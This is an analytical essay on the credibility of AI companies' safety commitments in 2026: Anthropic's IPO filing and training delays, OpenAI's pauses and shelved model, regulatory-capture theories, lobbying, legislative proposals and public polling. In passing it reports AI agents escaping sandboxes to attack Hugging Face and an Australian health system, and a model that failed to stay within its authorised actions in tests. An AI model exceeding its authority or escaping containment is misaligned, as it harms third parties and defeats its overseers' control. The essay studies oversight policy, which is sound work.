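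Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than the headlines about it suggested. The draft that reporters saw in September spent about 80 of its 261 pages on risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that they commonly disclose a wide range of risks before listing.

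In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, it would be odd to tone it down in the document that sells the shares. But Anthropic may also be stressing danger to legislators and normality to investors, in which case neither group should rely only on what it is told.

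Safety spending would be better evidence than the tone of a document, but Hindustan Times found no figure for it in the draft. Anthropic has said separately that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. That is some evidence, but it is limited because it covers a single week that the company chose.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had already paid a "real and continuing price" in the spring for one of its safety positions. The charge also distracts from the article's more practical question of who will be able to stop Anthropic's next model now that the company is going public, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

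### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Pausing may be a costly signal because rivals can keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals and gain nothing, so a careless company has little reason to pause voluntarily.

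Some of the year's delays were involuntary. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These delays are not evidence that either company is careful, because a careless company would have had to accept them too.

OpenAI's summer pause is a borderline case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in "forced" the company to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI announced in August that, for two weeks, it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning, aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The length of the pause comes from OpenAI's own account. The company lost training time shortly before a major launch, but Astra still began to reach customers on 3 September. With its agents' attack in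 the news, even a careless company would probably have paused to avoid a second one.

The 11-day stoppage in September is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI itself disclosed the DNS failure and stopped much more than the affected run, weeks before asking investors for money. But it may still have acted out of self-interest, since another break-in then could have done far more damage than losing 11 days.

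OpenAI decided in late September not to release a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a month later Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available. OpenAI gave up a chance to respond. But it was still selling the existing Astra, and selling it well if its pitch to investors was accurate.

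The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to confirm than a pause in training because customers could see that OpenAI had not released the model, though they could not see the test results. Commercial interest could largely explain the decision, since an agent that exceeds its authority is a defective product that might expose OpenAI to lawsuits. The decision is reasonable evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model that does badly in its tests. It provides little evidence about the company's sandboxes, because the problem was how the model behaved, not whether a sandbox could contain it.

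### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, before a model learns to behave as an assistant. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

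Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has some support from the evaluators at METR, who estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now loses roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. This may be a better signal than the delay. Those people can't improve the next product while they are securing the network, and many employees would know if Anthropic had not moved them.

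Anthropic gave up much less in immediate sales. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released updated versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei refers to "costly delays". But a model whose pre-training hasn't started has no customers yet, and Anthropic may be able to sell some of the computing power that pre-training would have used.

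Anthropic says it gave up more earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This delay was longer and affected a model that already existed, but outsiders learned of the sacrifice only afterwards, from the company.

Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, but also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. This is mostly right, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its public prospectus on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says that Anthropic gave this delay as an example in its risk factors and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. It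 was probably the same delay. Inventing facts in a prospectus is a legal risk, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent bad news.

Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the exact length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A start date announced in advance and confirmed by an embedded evaluator would largely meet that request.

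In the prospectus, Anthropic explained the delay by saying it wanted better protection against the theft of its model weights and intellectual property. This also weakens the signal, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect them too. The November announcement added work on alignment, including better reinforcement learning environments, which is more relevant to whether a model will try to escape. In terms of the worked example, the delay falls somewhere between the checked and unchecked versions, and I don't think it should move a reader's estimate nearly as far as 80 per cent.

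Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors welcome caution. The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) notes that the share joined a major MSCI index at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy it. An earlier *Anthropic-Aktie* article (2026) cites the investment site Motley Fool, which credited a general recovery in AI shares and said the essay was not driving the price. The rise does suggest that the six-week delay did not frighten investors. If they were rewarding the delay, it cost the founders less than it seemed to and was a weaker signal.

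### The 14-day rule

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, addresses the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

Under the rule, Anthropic loses up to two weeks of faster research for each new model. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a careful company would want to spend some of that time testing the model anyway. The rule also exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what qualifies as such research. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could reasonably count as safety work and would also make the model more useful to customers.

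Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic follows the rule, but an embedded evaluator with access to usage records could. The rule also helps Anthropic politically, because Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and he can ask for that more easily after voluntarily accepting a shorter wait. This benefit doesn't make the rule insincere, and the rule improves on a pledge from June that, according to Tech Trenches, applied only if every rival slowed down too.

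### Recruitment and the "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that commercial pressure can favour safety. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company said when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 that its safety policy gave it an economic incentive to build safeguards in time, because otherwise it would have to hold back models and might lose customers. It also said the policy had started a "race to the top" in which companies competed to have the best safety systems.

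Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". This is plausible, since a small number of researchers can choose among several rich employers. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them.

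Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to get the job, which gives the rejected company a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic cannot lead this race without racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances compel its choice in ways that aren't obvious.

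If a practice succeeded, it would also become less useful as a signal, because careless companies would adopt it too, as they did with Responsible Care, perhaps only in name. Readers would then have to look at how well each company carried it out.

Another objection is that Anthropic supports safety measures only while they suit it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that hinder it. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did postpone its listing, and the Los Angeles Times links Altman's decision to mounting safety risks, though OpenAI could still raise money privately.

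The listing is not a very good test, because postponing it would not have made any model safer. Karpf's prediction about revisions is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when competition made it inconvenient. January will provide some evidence. Anthropic could publish a list of the security and alignment work it finished before starting pre-training, and let its evaluators say whether the work was enough.

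## What companies and governments want from each other

OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress in 2026 for binding safety rules on companies like themselves, while President Trump opposed broad restrictions. Companies do not usually ask for regulation that their government is reluctant to impose. A containment promise may be partly meant for legislators, so it helps to know what the company wants from them. Economists have three well-known explanations for why a company might support rules on itself, and each predicts different conduct.

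### Three theories of why companies support rules

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs rather than the public. A company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule and lobbies hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler wrote that industries seek subsidies, limits on new competitors and help against substitutes. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. If Stigler's theory holds for AI, a developer would ask for licences that newcomers struggle to get and for restrictions on rival products.

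Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they sold more when the shops were shut. With AI, people who are sincerely worried make the public case for a rule, and a developer that stands to profit works on the details. The details can matter a great deal, as they did in the 1970s when American producers of high-sulphur coal sided with environmentalists who wanted scrubbers on all new coal power stations. Scrubbers gave the stations' operators less reason to buy cleaner coal from elsewhere. A developer can also play both roles, since its founders may fear AI and own shares in the company.

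Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), modelled companies that promise just enough to keep a law from passing. The companies first choose how much to do voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign, which always succeeds, would cost 4. If the companies voluntarily do something worth 6, a law would add only 4, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. If a scandal makes campaigning easier and lowers its cost to 1, the companies have to offer 9 to prevent a campaign. A developer that follows this model promises the most when a law looks most likely.

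The public can benefit from this, because it gets much of what a law would provide without having to campaign for one. Maxwell and his colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, as the model predicts. But in the model, companies do what they offer and the public can see it, and neither is certain when an AI developer promises a sandbox.

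### What the developers backed, opposed and paid for

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required risk assessments and a way to shut models down (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). The governor vetoed it. The next year, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a few days before it passed. OpenAI instead asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating it down to roughly the level of California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it.

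By June 2026 OpenAI was promoting state laws itself. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*, it wanted key states to pass uniform legislation that would together amount to a national framework. Some of the laws it has backed require little of developers. On 9 September it announced support for four Californian bills, including SB 813, which creates a way to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that SB 813 does not oblige any developer to hire one. California enacted the bill the same day, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help it pass.

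The bigger fight has been over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration for it in 2025, and a Senate draft would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze, arguing that the technology would change in far less than ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate dropped the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

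In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, to evaluate the most capable ones. In exchange, the law would override state laws on the same risks. However, CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the main requirements depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. The law could therefore override state rules that already work before its own evaluations were ready.

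The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were leading backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework over state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed the Act, but Brockman used his own money to help fund a campaign against its sponsor. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees to back state candidates friendly to AI, and The New York Times put its planned spending at $65 million.

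Google and Meta also disagree about whether there should be a regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object to the Hassabis plan because FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, whereas an AI version would have neither such laws nor such an agency.

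Stigler's theory fits this record only partly. It describes an industry that wants regulation, but much of the AI industry's money went into avoiding it. The theory fits better on rules that restrict substitutes, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter defending these models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has released no such model, did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *ai safety*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while seeking to forbid whatever makes them good. Stigler would expect Anthropic to want that kind of rule, but a company worried about misuse could also want it, because nobody can recall these models once they are released.

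The third theory, about promising just enough, fits OpenAI better. The company opposed a strict state bill, later supported milder ones, and then offered to accept federal testing if Congress removed the states' power to go further.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law, and hours later Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the industry to agree on. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists what Amodei wants:

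- risk assessments that cover internal training and use as well as release;
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties;
- evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps to improve later ones;
- a power to block training or deployment if a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

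The first and last of these would apply to a model that is still in its sandbox. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a federal law that stops states from going further and protects companies that obey it from liability.

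Anthropic asked lawmakers for less in private than it had proposed in public. After a draft bill it had shared with them leaked, critics objected that the bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Ramzanali and Lenhart say critics also doubted that any model would be dangerous enough to meet the bill's standard for blocking. The bill would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, whereas Anthropic's public framework in June had asked for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for assigning them, so that companies could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. The episode is a good reason to give the bills a company gives legislators more weight than its chief executive's essays.

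In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a company would have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They did not ask for a law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a consequence for breaking the rules.

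The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the successive words of a text, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from 10 equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

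An industry agreement with no one to check compliance, proposed just as a law becomes more likely, is roughly what Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett would predict. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that their victories and public concern had improved the chances of safety legislation. The next day, OpenAI published a policy agenda calling for enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

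The timing is only suggestive, though. Two months before the election, OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A gate sounds stronger than the June blueprint, which ruled out any power to block. OpenAI has now asked for both a law and an agreement among companies, and its lobbying in the new Congress will be better evidence of which it prefers. Amodei's proposal fits the theory less well, because a company trying to prevent a law would not normally outline one.

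Both plans also depend on permission from the government. In September Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can violate competition law, since cartels do the same thing. An agreement to slow down might make AI safer, but it might also let every member spend less on competing. Legislators who permit such an agreement could require its terms to be public and reserve the right to end it.

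### Whether the safety campaign is regulatory capture

When David Sacks accused Anthropic on X in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy, he added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The post leaves out the reasoning, but the usual argument has four premises:

1. Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. A company has to hire lawyers, write reports and pay auditors whatever its size.
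2. Large companies can absorb a fixed cost and small ones cannot. A bill of $5 million a year is 0.01 per cent of $50 billion in revenue, and half of $10 million.
3. Anthropic's warnings lead legislators to pass such rules.
4. Anthropic gives the warnings, at least in part, because the rules will hold back its smaller competitors.

The first premise is largely true, and the second follows if the rule applies to small companies. SB 53 mostly does not apply to them. Its fuller duties apply only to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with revenue of $10 million does not have to publish a safety framework. OpenAI's September proposal would also exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly stressed that rules should not burden smaller companies not working at the frontier.

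A supporter of Sacks could fairly reply that he was complaining about state AI laws in general, and that some of them, such as Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, covered much smaller companies. A start-up may also hope to become a frontier developer, in which case a threshold only postpones the cost. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar objection to Amodei's November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He argued that rules for companies with armies of lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. But a company that has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million a year can afford some lawyers. For most would-be rivals, the price of computing power is a much bigger obstacle than the price of an audit.

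Sacks's third premise gives Anthropic too much credit. Legislators had other reasons to act, and after July 2026 they had the incidents themselves.

The fourth premise is about motive. Anthropic's defenders point out that the rules it supports bind Anthropic, but a rule burdens a company less if the company already follows it. Karpf makes this point when he says that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Rules that go beyond Anthropic's current practice are better evidence of sincerity, and the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would slow whoever was in front and let the others catch up.

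Having no rule also creates burdens, and many of them fall on people who have no say. Hugging Face and the Australian health department had to deal with OpenAI's agents although neither had agreed to take part in a test. Informal control also favours large companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the restrictions the government placed on new Anthropic and OpenAI models in June ended through informal negotiations. A start-up without contacts in Washington would probably have found negotiating harder than filing a report.

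The charge is strong against particular clauses, such as company-paid evaluators and the override of state laws, but weak against the campaign for frontier safety rules as a whole. Sacks also had his own interests as a venture capitalist, whose business is investing in start-ups.

### What governments want

Governments want AI to be safe, but they also want to stay ahead of China. InfoCom reports that Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules. Amodei cites the same rivalry to argue for tighter export controls, which he says would preserve America's lead and give its companies room to be careful. He and OpenAI both support three bills that would track exported Nvidia chips more closely, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Stigler argued that industries seek regulation that benefits them,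 and these bills would also hold back Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese competitors. The security argument may still be right, but legislators should not count support for these bills as a sacrifice.

The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By February 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The dispute was about how the department could use the model, not about containment, but every developer could see that it might lose the government's business by keeping a safety commitment. A department that depends on a model also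 has a reason to want the next version on time.

Many officials also want to appear in control without slowing growth. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies for 30 days' notice of powerful new models, which let the administration show that it was paying attention without obliging anyone to delay a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require testing, an unusual request for a company to make of a president.

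Opposition legislators who did not approve the current arrangements can gain from calling them inadequate, whether or not they are. The new Congress may therefore produce stricter bills than the administration wants, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts a possible clash with Trump.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. The worry is fair, because a government could use this power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it relied on. A law can limit the danger by stating the grounds for blocking a model, requiring written reasons, and letting the company appeal. The informal controls of June had much weaker protections.

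### What a voluntary agreement gives each side

The Accord gave everyone who signed it benefits that did not require any sandbox to improve. The companies got the president's approval at a time of public alarm, and wording loose enough that they could decide for themselves what "robust" controls were. They also gained a head start on any later law, since the Accord says it may eventually make sense to codify its steps, and legislators often begin from an existing text. The administration got a public ceremony and a set of promises without a vote in Congress, a new agency or a fight with the industry.

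The public may still gain from a voluntary agreement. Amodei argues that companies should set standards while legislation is under way, because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, and no federal law could have produced an auditor that fast. A good voluntary agreement can also test an idea before a legislature makes it compulsory.

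But an agreement that works as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett describe may last only as long as the threat of legislation. If the new Congress deadlocks, the companies will have less reason to hire a demanding auditor or publish a detailed standard. Amodei has welcomed the Accord, but according to InfoCom he has also argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. Legislators who want the Accord to work should therefore keep drafting the law.

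### A short test for a policy proposal

Three questions will expose most of the problems in a proposal, whether it comes from a company or a government.

A proposed rule should bind its proposer and require something the proposer does not already do. It should cover training and testing as well as released models.

Exempting small companies from a rule answers much of the charge of regulatory capture. Exemptions from state law or from liability benefit large companies, which should have to give something substantial in return.

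The proposal should specify who does the checking, who pays for it, and what happens if a company fails a check. If the checker can only make recommendations, the company still decides what to do.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Whom it exempts, and from what | Who checks, and with what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint, as in Mowshowitz | Developers of the most capable models | Those developers, from state laws on the same risks | CAISI, which could not block a release |
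| The Accord | Six signatories | Everyone who did not sign | An auditor each company chooses, with no stated power |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, as in Ramzanali and Lenhart | Frontier developers | Those developers, from state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Evaluators the companies pay; a power to block that critics expect nobody to use |
| Amodei's November outline, as in InfoCom | Developers of the most advanced models, including in internal training | Nobody from liability or, in most areas, from stricter state laws | Government agencies or licensed third parties, with a power to block |
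| Altman and Brockman's limits, as in Constantin | Laboratories that agree to them | Any laboratory that does not agree | Nobody named |

Amodei's proposal does best, but it is only an outline, and Anthropic's leaked draft shows how much a proposal can lose when it is turned into a bill. Even a good bill can produce little more than paperwork. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and follows a different one in practice. An inspector who read only the first would learn what the company tells the state, but would still need to examine the sandbox to check whether it contains the model.

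## How public fear shapes the political response

Legislators answer to voters, and most American voters were uneasy about AI long before a model escaped from a sandbox. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 52 per cent again in late June 2026, about three weeks before Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. The year's incidents seem to have changed politicians' actions much more than people's answers to pollsters.

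### What people told pollsters

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question before and after the July disclosures. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that in March 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, put the figure at 53 per cent, a difference smaller than the March poll's margin of error.

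Opinion about the speed of development also looks stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held that view in February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The comparison is rough, because 16 per cent told Pew they were not sure, while almost everyone in the October poll gave one of the three main answers.

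Fear of catastrophe is harder to measure, since the result depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found in September that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked about the size of the risk, only 33 per cent called the risk of human extinction high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in which 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. These results are compatible, but headlines based on different polls could give very different impressions of how afraid the public is.

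People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the two concerns in the same order. Even a perfect sandbox cannot stop a criminal from using a released model, so it would not address the more common fear.

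The fear most relevant to containment, that AI will hack secure computer systems, is widespread. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent of respondents, including majorities in both parties, called this risk high, more than said the same of job losses, inequality or extinction. The parties differ more on extinction, which 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans called a high risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that this division is recent. Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and has barely changed among conservatives. A legislator who wants votes from both parties would do better to talk about hacking than extinction.

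### Jobs and data centres

Much of the anger about AI is unrelated to fears of losing control of it. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Voters asked to choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In the October AP-NORC poll, which let people give several priorities, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

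Opposition to data centres is also distinct from general fear of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who opposed having one nearby mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition grew by 12 points between spring and summer, while opinions on AI's effects and on regulation stayed essentially the same. If general fear of AI had driven the increase, those opinions should have changed too.

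Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill.

The polls below are the ones that allow a comparison over time.

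| Fear | Poll | What people were asked | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Pew, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026, in McClain and Park | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned | 52% in 2023, 37% in 2021 |
| Personal harm | Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026, in Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives | 53% more harm | 55% in March, from 1,397 adults |
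| Extinction | YouGov, September 2026, in YouGov | Whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| Lost jobs | Pew, same June survey, in McClain and Park | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer | 64% in 2024 |
| Local data centres | Annenberg, summer 2026, in Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether they would oppose or support new ones in their area | 61% opposed | 49% in spring |

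A politician can respond to "anger about AI" by capping electricity bills or paying to retrain workers. These may be good policies, but they wouldn't make a sandbox more secure. Readers who hear that a government has acted on public concern about AI therefore need to know which concern it addressed.

### How fear becomes policy

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) helps explain why escaped agents attract so much attention when they have done so little damage. Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on many qualities and found that two groups of qualities explained most of the differences in the ratings. One is dread, which includes a feeling of no control and the potential for catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high if a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked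 nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

Slovic also argued that a small accident can have large consequences if people take it as a sign of what a poorly understood technology might do next. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it did enormous harm to the nuclear industry. The Hugging Face break-in is similar, since people were mostly frightened that a more capable model might do the same thing.

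Thomas Birkland calls this kind of event a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he describes such events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and says the public learns of them at almost the same time as officials. Officials then can't agree on a response in private before the public knows, and groups that already wanted a change can point to a visible failure of existing policy. The July disclosures fit this description. The Medicare breach fits less well, because Australian officials had two weeks to prepare before the prime minister announced it.

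Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how fear can also reinforce itself, because a danger seems more likely the more often people hear about it. People who know little about a subject reasonably treat other people's alarm as evidence. Others repeat the alarm, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want approval. Activists and companies can start this process deliberately. The danger may still be real, but how much people talk about it is no longer a good guide to its size. The same pressures can suppress fear, which may be one reason conservatives' concern about extinction stayed flat while a Republican president dismissed the warnings.

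*Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes an issue-attention cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then realises what a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Downs thought that programmes and agencies created during the period of enthusiasm often outlast it. The programmes and agencies a government sets up while people are alarmed therefore matter more than its statements.

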